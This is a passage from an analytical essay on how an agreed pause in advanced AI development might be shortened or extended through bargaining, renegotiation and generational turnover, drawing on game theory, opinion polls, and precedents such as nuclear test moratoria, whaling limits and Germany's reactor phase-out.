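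Agreements that depend on a measurement do work in business. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of contracts between start-ups and their investors, some of which give the investors control of the board if earnings fall below a set figure. Nobody can check a 27% chance of human extinction the way accountants check earnings, especially as there is only one launch.

A risk level also makes existing people wait longer if research is slow. The risk would fall to 27.3% in about 15 years if it declined by 4% a year, but in about 60 years if it declined by 1% a year. If progress stopped, the launch would never happen. With a fixed date, existing people know when the wait will end, but the longtermists have to accept whatever risk remains.

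### A bargain that ignores missed dates

Another rule from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories rather than people. They explain that it satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options the parties hadn't chosen doesn't change the outcome. The passing of year 11.3 removes such an option. Critics of the condition say that the best result a party can hope for should affect what it settles for. Under the halfway rule it does, so existing people get a worse deal as their preferred dates pass.

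To apply the Nash rule, we need to know how much the longtermists value each date. Suppose they want to maximise the chance that humanity reaches the launch and survives it. Suppose also that other disasters have about a 0.35% chance of ending civilisation each year before the launch. Their best date is then year 60. If the launch never happens when talks fail, the rule chooses year 21.

If the same people reopen the talks later, the rule chooses year 21 again. The survivors still rank the remaining dates as they did at the signing. They are now more likely to live to any of those dates, and humanity is more likely to reach them, but for each side this raises the gain from every remaining date by the same proportion. The product of the two sides' gains is therefore still largest at the same date. If the talks also include the children born since the signing, the rule chooses year 27.4 when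 the sides meet in year 21, and repeated talks delay the launch until about year 29.9.

| How the sides settle | Date agreed in year 0 | Date after repeated talks, with turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between their dates | year 35.7 | approaches year 60 |
| Halfway between their risk levels | year 29.9 | year 33.4 |
| Nash rule, with no launch if talks fail | year 21.0 | year 29.9 |

The Nash result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If failure meant an immediate launch instead of no launch, the rule applied at the signing would choose about year 15. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that when the parties are moral theories, there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, so whoever uses the rule has to assume an outcome. When the parties are governments, there is such a fact, but it may change once they have built the means to enforce a pause.

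### A pause can be extended, but a launch is final

If the sides extend the pause, they can still launch or extend it again the next year, but no later agreement can undo a launch, and if it goes wrong there is nobody left to negotiate. Someone who is unsure can therefore support one more year of waiting without ruling out a launch. Twenty such extensions may add up to a delay that she would have refused at the start, and the delay is irreversible for people who die during it.

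Because a launch can't be undone, longtermists are at a disadvantage if they can't reliably prevent one, since a government or developer that wants to launch has to succeed only once. If there is a 2% chance each year that a pause collapses into a launch, a 20-year pause has a 67% chance of lasting, and a pause extended to year 60 has a 30% chance. Longtermists who keep pressing for extensions therefore take a growing risk of an early launch that they don't control. Bostrom expects that competition between several developers would probably prevent endless postponement, and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

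Game theorists also ask whether a bargain that benefits every party at the start will keep benefiting each of them as circumstances change. *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2001) brings together research on this question in games where players can reopen negotiations at any moment. Suppose either side can end a 20-year pause and trigger an immediate launch by withdrawing its support. In year 0, the pause is better for existing people than an immediate launch. From year 16.2 onwards, the people then alive would rather launch at once than wait for year 20. Their negotiators could accept the early years of the pause, which they wanted anyway, and then withdraw.

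Renegotiation can move the launch in either direction, depending on which choice needs both sides' consent. If launching does, the longtermists can hold out for more time. If continuing the pause does, the negotiators for existing people can bring the launch forward.

### Threats that the parties would carry out

Each side could try to protect the bargain by threatening to punish the other for breaking it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that such threats work when the punishment hurts both sides. In an example with invented payoffs, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets −1. They might agree that after any cheating, both will cheat forever. But once someone has cheated, both would do better to overlook it and return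 to cooperation. They will probably agree to do that if they can talk, so the threat won't deter a player who foresees it.

Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stricter kind of agreement. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it meets two conditions:

- Neither player ever gains by departing from it alone.
- It never leads the players into a future that both of them like less than some other future for which the same agreement provides.

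The second condition rules out punishing a cheater by having both players cheat forever, since both would rather go back to cooperating. A better punishment is for the cheater to cooperate for a few rounds while the other player cheats. The injured player gets 3 in each of these rounds, so he has no reason to forgive early. A cheater who cares enough about the future accepts −1 in these rounds to get back to 2.

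*A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) identifies an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of when such agreements are possible, and gives a correct proof under slightly stricter conditions.

A pacing compromise can easily avoid dates that both sides would want to change. In the eighty-year world, any launch date between year 16.2 and year 60 works, because when that year arrives, the people alive want to launch and the longtermists want to wait. Turnover makes earlier dates unstable. Suppose the longtermists had little power at the signing and accepted year 12. If nobody had been born since, the negotiators for existing people would insist on launching that year. Once they also represent the children born since the signing, they would rather wait. The longtermists would too, so both sides would agree to abandon the date.

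The slide from year 35.7 towards year 60 has a different cause. Existing people lose at every step, and their negotiators concede only because the longtermists can block the launch. To prevent the slide, the negotiators need a punishment they would be willing to carry out. An immediate launch would work best because they already want one, but they can threaten it only if they control the technology. A secret and careless race to launch might hurt both sides, so the longtermists could probably persuade the negotiators to drop it. The longtermists could respond to a planned early launch by lengthening the pause, which they would be glad to do. But they would have to discover the plan in time, because nobody can punish a launch after it has happened.

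Farrell and Maskin also assume that the same two players meet forever. A launch happens once, and the sides have less future cooperation to lose as it approaches, unless they also depend on each other for trade or security.

The people on each side also change. By year 35.7 in the eighty-year world, about 45% of the people alive were born after the signing. Everyone under about 68, or 85% of the population, would personally gain if the launch were postponed to year 47.8, because they would live to see it and the risk would be lower. But older people would lose so much that the population's total expected years of life would fall. Negotiators who go by that total would oppose the extension, while those who follow the majority would join the longtermists in asking for it. New longtermists would keep asking for year 60.

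### A parliament in one person's head

The same bargain can take place in the mind of a single planner who isn't sure whether a person-affecting or an impersonal view is right. Bostrom (2009) proposed that such a planner imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest that the delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This gives large parties a reason to bargain with small ones, because they think an option with few votes could still win. The planner actually chooses the option with the most votes, so that a less popular one can't win by chance. This deception works only because the delegates are imaginary, since real ones would eventually notice it.

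Suppose a planner gives each view a probability of 50%. If the delegates don't reach a deal, half will vote for year 11.3 and half for year 60, so they expect something like a coin toss between the two. Under the same assumptions about other disasters as before, both parties prefer any date between about year 24 and year 43 to the coin toss, so they could agree on year 35.7. But if the parliament meets again in year 35.7, the delegates must choose between launching immediately and waiting until year 60. Both parties would then prefer year 47.8 to a coin toss, and the date could move later, as it does between governments.

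Turnover changes what the person-affecting delegates ask for, but not how many seats each theory gets. That depends on the planner's confidence in the theory, not on how many people are alive.

Money is easier to divide between moral theories than a launch is. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider donors who split their money between charities according to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. A donor can support both causes today, so neither depends on her keeping a promise to pay decades later.

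A planner could prevent the slide by settling the whole schedule in one session. Newberry and Ord explain that a parliament that decides one issue at a time can end up with a series of choices that is worse than another series by every theory's standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She finds two theories equally plausible. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction, while common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each, and both theories score 0 on average. If they bargain over the two choices together, she lets two die and gives the money to preventing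 extinction, and both theories score 9.

A single session of a moral parliament on the pace of AI could give the longtermist delegates a long pause in exchange for a firm end date. But the planner would have to think through everything that might happen during the pause, and Newberry and Ord accept that a session covering all of a person's future choices would be too complicated to give much practical guidance. They leave open when the parliament should meet again and when it may repeal its decisions.

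## Who would push to end a pause early or extend it, and what do past schedules show?

Officials, voters, patients, companies and foreign governments would put pressure on negotiators who reopen a pause. Bostrom's models use a person's life expectancy to predict when they should want the pause to end. Opinion polls and earlier agreements give some idea of whether people behave that way.

### People with decades left to live

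In a footnote, Bostrom describes two ways a temporary pause could go on indefinitely. One is hyperbolic discounting, or caring far more about the present than the near future while making little distinction between later dates. Bostrom's example is someone who resolves to go swimming but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this, which is absurdly high for any other decision.

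An official who discounted this way would be like the saver described earlier, who always plans to start saving after one more indulgence. She would schedule a launch a year ahead, but when the day came she would delay it by a week to avoid the immediate fear and blame, and a week later she would delay it again.

In Bostrom's other mechanism, which doesn't depend on weakness of will, the people with influence over the launch always belong to an age group that benefits from waiting. A minister who is 45 when the pause begins has good reason to wait 25 years for a safer launch. At 70 she may want the launch soon, but by then she has retired, and her 45-year-old successor has the same reason to wait that she had.

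This describes some people with influence over AI today better than it describes others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are in their early forties, but Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown and that Trump has resisted one. These positions happen to fit their ages, but the company leaders want a slowdown because it would give regulation time to catch up, and Trump resists one because he is worried about China.

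Voters might wait even longer than officials. A planner who adds up everyone's expected years of life gives great weight to old people, who could lose centuries by waiting, but in a referendum each of them has only one vote. If people vote only according to their own life expectancy, each voter's risk threshold is given by the earlier formula, with h as her chance of dying in the coming year. A launch wins a majority once the catastrophe risk falls to the threshold of the median-age voter.

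In a rich country, a 49-year-old has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying within a year, so her threshold is just under 10%. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, it takes about 80 years to reach that threshold. If the median voter were 60, with about a 0.8% chance of dying within a year, the threshold would be 26% and the launch would come in about year 33. An ageing electorate could therefore shorten a pause by decades, but these voters would still wait much longer than the planner in the eighty-year world, who launches in year 16.2.

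### People who can't wait

Bostrom expects people who are old, ill, poor or miserable to prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal. They have less to lose if it goes wrong, and the old and ill are less likely to be alive for a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, but according to Bostrom their people still have fewer years left on average, because their life expectancy is so much lower. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually choose an earlier date.

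The demand for an early launch would outlast the people who first made it. Someone who supports a pause at 50 may oppose it at 70, and others fall ill every year. Patients can be effective campaigners. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS and their supporters protested against slow drug approval in the United States, and the regulator created faster ways to approve treatments for life-threatening diseases.

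Companies and their investors have a financial reason to want a pause to end early, especially if they already have a system they aren't allowed to deploy. But some companies might prefer the pause to continue, because it would protect sales of their older, permitted models from a new competitor with a much better one.

The strongest pressure to end a pause early may come from rivals. In 2023, researchers and campaigners who were worried about AI held an online debate about pausing it, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that AI progress in countries outside the agreement would set a deadline for the countries inside it, because political pressure to lift the pause would grow as the outsiders caught up. Belrose also expected the decision about when to lift it to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety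 research. Supporters of a short, well-timed pause planned around such a deadline, reasoning that if China is two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years.

How long a pause lasts therefore depends on who imposes it. Bostrom distinguishes three cases:

- **A leading developer uses up its lead.** It takes extra precautions while it is still ahead, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months.
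- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer, and is more likely to last too long if it results from a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.
- **Governments agree on an international ban.** If they enforce it tightly, AI development can't continue anywhere, so no competitor can bring the ban to an end.

Bostrom is less worried about endless delay when developers compete. But a pause of several decades would almost certainly need an international ban, and governments could keep it going that long only by suppressing competition, which would remove the main safeguard against postponing the launch forever.

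### Could a pause go on forever?

Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that people who wanted a short, well-planned pause might get an indefinite one. *Pause For Thought* reports that Barnett cited temporary bans that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering, and regulators so strict that an industry almost stopped building. Barnett also saw a danger in ending a long pause. Computer chips would keep improving during it, so AI might leap ahead as soon as developers could use them. Preventing that leap would require continuing the pause under increasingly harsh international enforcement.

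The prospect of a sudden leap gives governments another reason to extend a pause, and that reason grows stronger each year even if the population stays the same. This prospect also weakens Bostrom's assumption that risk falls steadily during a delay, because the launch could become more dangerous even as safety research progresses.

Some supporters of a pause reply that a serious one would have no fixed length. Governments would lift it once people broadly agreed that AI was safe or that the remaining risk was worth taking. David Manheim, who favoured regulation in the debate, also saw little reason to expect a fixed-length pause, though Barnett persuaded him that one was more plausible than he had thought. Manheim came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not accept that governments would keep a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant.

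Generational turnover also affects an open-ended pause, even though there is no end date to miss. If the pause ends only when people agree to end it, births and deaths change who has to agree. This rule also favors anyone who wants more time, because the pause continues as long as people disagree. The longtermists in the earlier bargaining examples would no longer have to break an agreement to get an extension.

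Alexander doubted that any pause could be permanent, because training methods and hardware improve until people can build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. A forecasting tool then predicted transformative AI in 2040, and Alexander could push that date back only to 2070, even by assuming drastic limits on computing power. But Alexander wasn't entirely reassured that a pause would end, since people a century ago would have thought it equally impossible for California to almost stop building houses. Generational turnover would also matter a great deal over a 30-year delay. In the UN projections, well over a third of the people alive at the end of it would have been born after it began.

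### What old and young people say

In the United States, where pollsters have asked most often about the pace of AI, surveys find that most people of all ages want it to slow down. Old people would be the most impatient for advanced AI if people followed their own interests as Bostrom describes them, but the surveys don't show this pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

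The polls differ on which age group is more worried about the speed of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no difference in February, when 61% to 65% of each age group said AI was advancing too quickly. In a poll of voters described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to call it too fast. In the September poll, according to Fortune, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over.

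Age groups differ more clearly on questions about regulation and the effects of AI. The table compares the youngest and oldest groups in surveys by YouGov (2026), the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI (2026)), and Fox News, and in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | View | Youngest group | Oldest group |
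|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
| AIPI, June | No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | 76% | 91% |
| Fox News | Regulating AI is urgent | 69% | 84% |
| Pew Research Center, February | AI will have a negative effect on society | 48% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will have a negative effect on the country | 47% | 30% |
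| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | AI will have a positive effect on medical research | 43% | 63% |

(The youngest group is 18 to 34 in the AIPI survey and under 30 in the others. The oldest is 50 and over in the Pew survey and 65 and over in the others.)

Older people are more optimistic about what AI will do, especially for medicine, but also more likely to want strict limits on it. Self-interest would predict the opposite. Low expectations for medical research don't explain this, since nearly two-thirds of older people expect AI to help with it. Old people also generally value living longer. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health.

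Bostrom anticipated that people's stated opinions might not match their interests. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about their grandchildren or future generations, misjudge what would be good for them, or give the answer that sounds respectable. The surveys also asked a different question from the one in the models. Respondents were thinking about the AI they know and its effects on jobs, privacy and children, and nobody told them that a successful launch might let them live another 1,400 years. Some might answer differently if a cure for ageing looked close. For now, though, a politician who wanted to end a pause early couldn't count on older voters' support.

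The polls also don't show whether turnover would make the public more or less patient. Today's young adults may keep their opinions as they age, or they may come to think more like today's pensioners. Even if they keep their opinions, the effect is small. About a quarter of American adults are 65 or over. If people with the views of today's under-30s replaced all of them, and nobody else changed their mind, the share saying that AI is moving too fast would fall from 71% in YouGov's poll to about 67%.

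People change their minds much faster than the population turns over. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026), although only about 3% of adults had joined the adult population in those two years. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, and more than nine in ten respondents were the same people both times.

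Many Americans also want a pause to end when a condition is met, rather than on a set date. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligence is safe. If most people still thought the technology dangerous when an agreed launch date arrived, an extension would probably be popular regardless of who had been born since the agreement.

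### Four earlier schedules

Governments have made long agreements to limit other technologies and industries, some with a date for ending or reviewing the limit. Four well-known examples concern nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, whaling and Germany's nuclear power stations. They show what can move a date, but four chosen cases are not enough to estimate how often such schedules hold. In three of them, the first important decision came within about eleven years, before births and deaths had replaced much of the population.

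### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin. The suspension could then continue a year at a time if the talks and plans for inspection made progress. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped too.

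When the first year ended, the United States extended its suspension to the end of 1959. Eisenhower then announced that the country was free to resume testing but would give notice before it did. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers tested first. For the next 20 months, the moratorium depended only on these separate statements. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The United States began testing again two weeks later.

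Rivalry ended the US-Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. The two countries were in a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union wanted to improve its weapons, and France, which had never joined, had been testing since February 1960. A treaty had already become harder to reach because new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had believed. Kennedy kept to the moratorium after becoming president in January 1961, but Khrushchev, who had led the Soviet Union throughout, ended it. The moratorium lasted less than three years, so population turnover could hardly have mattered.

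This history fits Barnett's argument less well than it might seem. A permanent ban on above-ground tests followed in 1963, but the temporary ban had already collapsed. Governments negotiated the new treaty after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them and while the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout. The treaty also avoided the hardest disputes about inspection by allowing underground tests to continue.

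### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted an unlimited treaty, but Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons forever. The parties settled on a 25-year term. A conference would then decide by majority whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it lapse at once.

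At a 1995 conference in New York, more than a hundred countries supported extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Some others preferred a series of fixed-term extensions, which would have given them regular chances to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Since a majority was clearly in favour, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons received several promises, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Countries signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

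By 1995 about half the people in the world had been born since the treaty came into force, so it is the best of the four cases for seeing what turnover does. There is little sign that the newcomers changed the result. Almost every government had changed too, and the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main drafters, no longer existed. But most countries still had the same reason to want the treaty, to keep their neighbours from building nuclear weapons.

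Recent events had strengthened that reason. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine had agreed to give up the weapons on its territory. The end of the Cold War had also made it easier for the great powers to cooperate. A pause on AI might be less stable because, under a person-affecting view, the newcomers would benefit from a different date than the people they replaced.

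The extension also resembles the hold-up problem. The countries without nuclear weapons had kept their side of the bargain for 25 years and were still waiting for disarmament. The approaching end of the term was one of their best sources of leverage, and they traded it for promises that the nuclear powers have only partly kept.

### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The stated reason was that scientists didn't know enough about whale numbers to set safe limits. The commission was to complete a full assessment by 1990 and then consider setting other limits.

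The scientists hadn't finished the assessment by 1990, and the limits stayed at zero. Over the next few years, they concluded that some populations, including the minke whales around Antarctica, were large. They also worked out a cautious method for setting catch limits. The commission accepted the method in principle in 1994 but has never used it to allow commercial whaling. The chairman of its scientific committee had resigned in 1993 in protest at the delay.

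New evidence therefore supported ending the moratorium for some whales, but the moratorium continued, partly because several governments had come to oppose whaling as wrong in itself, however many whales there were. Others wanted a reliable inspection system first, with good reason, because Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had concealed enormous catches. National governments changed during these years, but no single election decided the matter.

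The voting rule mattered more. The commission needed a three-quarters majority to set the limits to zero, and it needs the same majority to raise them. In 2006 its members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but this was far short of three-quarters, so the moratorium stayed in place.

Eight years was too short for much turnover among people, but the commission had gained many new member countries. In the years before 1982, many countries with no whaling industry joined, and their votes made the moratorium possible. Later, countries sympathetic to whaling joined too, which allowed the 2006 declaration to pass. Of the four cases, this is the closest to what might happen in a long pause, because the commission reached a different result under the same rules when its members changed.

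Countries that badly wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it, so it wasn't bound by it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI pause couldn't survive exceptions like these, because a single launch would end the pause for everyone, while limited whaling by a few countries still leaves the remaining whales protected.

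### Germany's reactors

In 2000 Germany's coalition government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. The agreement capped the electricity each reactor could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer allowances between reactors, so the agreement set no exact closing date, but people expected the last reactor to shut in about 2021 or 2022.

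The closing date for Germany's nuclear reactors first moved after a change of government. Angela Merkel's conservatives formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats in 2009, and a year later the coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, as the companies had wanted. The last reactors could then have run until the mid-2030s.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. In June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the rest by the end of 2022, which made the temporary suspension permanent, as Barnett would expect.

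The same chancellor and parliament had reversed their own decision in less than a year, so neither turnover nor a change of government can explain the reversal. Merkel said the accident had changed her view of the risk because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. But it revealed little about German reactors, which don't face tsunamis of that kind. Politics also mattered. An important state election took place two weeks after the accident, and the Greens won enough votes to lead the state's government for the first time.

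The German schedule was easy to change because an ordinary parliamentary majority could do it. The whaling commission's members would have needed three-quarters of the votes to change theirs, and a single government could end the nuclear test moratorium. In an AI pause, the rule for changing the end date might likewise matter more than the ages of the people living under it.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut its gas supplies to Europe, the German government moved the closing date again, letting the last three nuclear reactors run for a few extra months. By then, polls suggested that most Germans thought closing them was a mistake. The reactors still shut down on 15 April 2023, about a year later than people had expected in 2000.

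## What could hold an agreed schedule in place?

A planner who expects her successors to move the launch date, or a party that expects the other side to reopen the bargain, can look for a precommitment device, which is an arrangement made now that makes a plan hard or impossible to abandon later. In the eighty-year world, a date that nobody could change would be worth up to 5.7 years of life to the average signer. If it also kept an agreed launch in year 20 from slipping to year 40, it would save her about 143 years. Some devices stop a pause from ending early and others stop it from going on too long, but few do both.

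### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1979 as a model of how people bind themselves. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, he explains that people may want to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and inconsistency over time. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or avoid learning that it exists.

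Each method has a counterpart in a pause on AI. Governments could destroy the chips that a launch would need, put up money that they would lose if they launched early, or agree to give a year's notice. They could also ban research into cheaper ways of building AI, so nobody learns how to launch without the chips.

Elster came to doubt that the self-binding model fits politics. Elster (2000, *Preface and Acknowledgments*) credits the change partly to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who objected that political actors want to bind other people and never themselves. Even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. Elster thinks Seip's objection is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding.

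Seip's remark describes a pacing compromise well. The longtermists want to stop the other side from launching early, and the negotiators for existing people want to stop the longtermists from extending the pause. Both sides would also bind children who aren't born yet, whether or not either has the right to. A commitment device could still be useful, since each side may accept limits on itself in return for limits on the other, but each will try to make the other's limits stronger than its own.

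In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. That is easy in the story because the Ulysses who begs for release is under a spell, but an official who wants to postpone a launch in year 11.3 for the sake of the children born since the signing is not. Governments also have no crew to hold them to a schedule, so they have to enforce it on one another.

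### Expiry dates

The simplest device is an automatic expiry date. The law or treaty behind the pause lapses on a set day unless somebody renews it, so people who want more time have to win a vote rather than block one. This keeps the pause from continuing just because nobody can agree to end it. It does little to stop the pause from ending early, since a legislature that can pass a law can usually repeal it.

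Renewal can become a habit. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers, several of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing some of them until 2020.

If developers are confident that nobody will renew the pause, they could spend its final years preparing to expand as soon as it lapses, Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Governments might then have to tighten the limits as the expiry date approached, which would make these limits harder to enforce. The date would also give lobbyists on both sides something to organise around.

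The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and a later agreement largely stopped Britain, the United States and Japan from building new battleships until the end of 1936. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the 1922 treaty. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day the agreements allowed.

Even a small increase in risk from such a rush could cancel the benefit of a pause. In the eighty-year world, if risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, waiting until year 20 gains the average signer only 17 years of life. A rush that raised the risk that year from 33.4% to just over 35% would leave her worse off than with no pause.

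### Votes needed to continue, and votes needed to stop

A treaty or law could require more than a simple majority for renewal. As calculated earlier, if people vote only according to their own life expectancy in a rich country where the median voter is 49 and a quarter of voters are over 65, a simple majority wouldn't choose to launch for about 80 years.

If continuing the pause takes a three-quarters majority, the over-65s can end it by themselves. A 65-year-old has roughly a 1.2% chance of dying within a year, which gives her a risk threshold of 35%, and the launch comes in about year 18. If launching takes a three-quarters majority instead, it has to wait until voters in their early thirties support it. Their chance of dying within a year is about 0.1%, their threshold is about 1.3%, and the launch comes after almost 180 years. Polls suggest that people don't vote this way, so the dates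 aren't predictions. But for the same electorate with the same opinions, the launch date differs by about 160 years depending on which side needs the extra votes.

A supermajority requirement does little to prevent a series of short extensions. In the eighty-year world, where people know when they will die, postponing the launch by one year harms only those who are already 79. Everyone younger gets another year of ordinary life followed by a safer launch. More than 98% of people would gain from each one-year extension, however many came before. A single 20-year extension would benefit only people under 60, who make up three-quarters of the population.

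Limiting the number of extensions works better. New START, a 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ran for ten years and could be extended by up to five. As Finke recounts, the two countries used all five years, Russia suspended its participation before they ended, and the treaty has expired. The cap prevented endless renewal, but it also left the two largest nuclear powers without the treaty's limits.

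### Rules that a majority can't change

Constitutional entrenchment prevents an ordinary majority from changing a rule. Amending the US Constitution, for example, normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A government that entrenched a pause would find it hard to give in to patients, companies or voters who wanted an early launch.

Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who admired the Persians because even their kings could not repeal an established law. Spinoza took this from the Book of Daniel. In that story, the king signs a decree, discovers that it condemns Daniel, and spends the day looking for a way to save him, but has to throw him to the lions because he cannot repeal the decree.

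An entrenched pause with no end date could likewise outlast the reasons for it, continuing long after AI is safe. A minority could keep it going, and Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks defenders of constitutions to justify that kind of power. A pause that expires has the opposite weakness, since it may end before AI is safe.

A constitution can also entrench a date. The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause before then. The date held for 20 years, and by the end most Americans had been born after the drafting. But the clause only prevented an early ban and did not require one in 1808. The trade ended on the first permitted day because a majority wanted it to. In the four years before the ban, traders brought about 40,000 captives into South Carolina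 alone.

A constitutionally entrenched launch date would face the same difficulty. A constitution can forbid a launch before year 20 and remove the government's power to forbid one afterwards, but it can't easily force a government to launch something its officials have come to think is dangerous.

### Treaties and notice periods

An international pause would rest on a treaty, and most treaties contain ways out. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 agreements chosen at random from those registered with the United Nations. More than half have a fixed term, according to *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019). *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that the share is just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones.

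Other exits are common too. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, finds that 70% of the 234 agreements let a country withdraw and 19% have escape clauses, which excuse a country from some obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 have no fixed term, no withdrawal clause and no escape clause.

Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a commitment more credible. When countries can't predict how an agreement will affect them, they are more likely to keep a promise that lasts five years than one that lasts forever. For example, when coffee-exporting countries negotiated quotas in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to expand. They could settle on a temporary division because they knew they would negotiate again, and they changed the quotas in later agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell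 from 39.2% to 30.8%, but the countries kept cooperating for decades.

Fixed terms also make agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without fixed terms took twice as long to negotiate. The extra time could matter for AI if developers carry on while governments talk.

The coffee agreements are a hopeful precedent for a pause made up of short terms, each negotiated with new evidence and a new population. But a breakdown in the coffee talks only made prices unstable until the next round, whereas if talks on AI broke down and somebody launched, there might not be another round.

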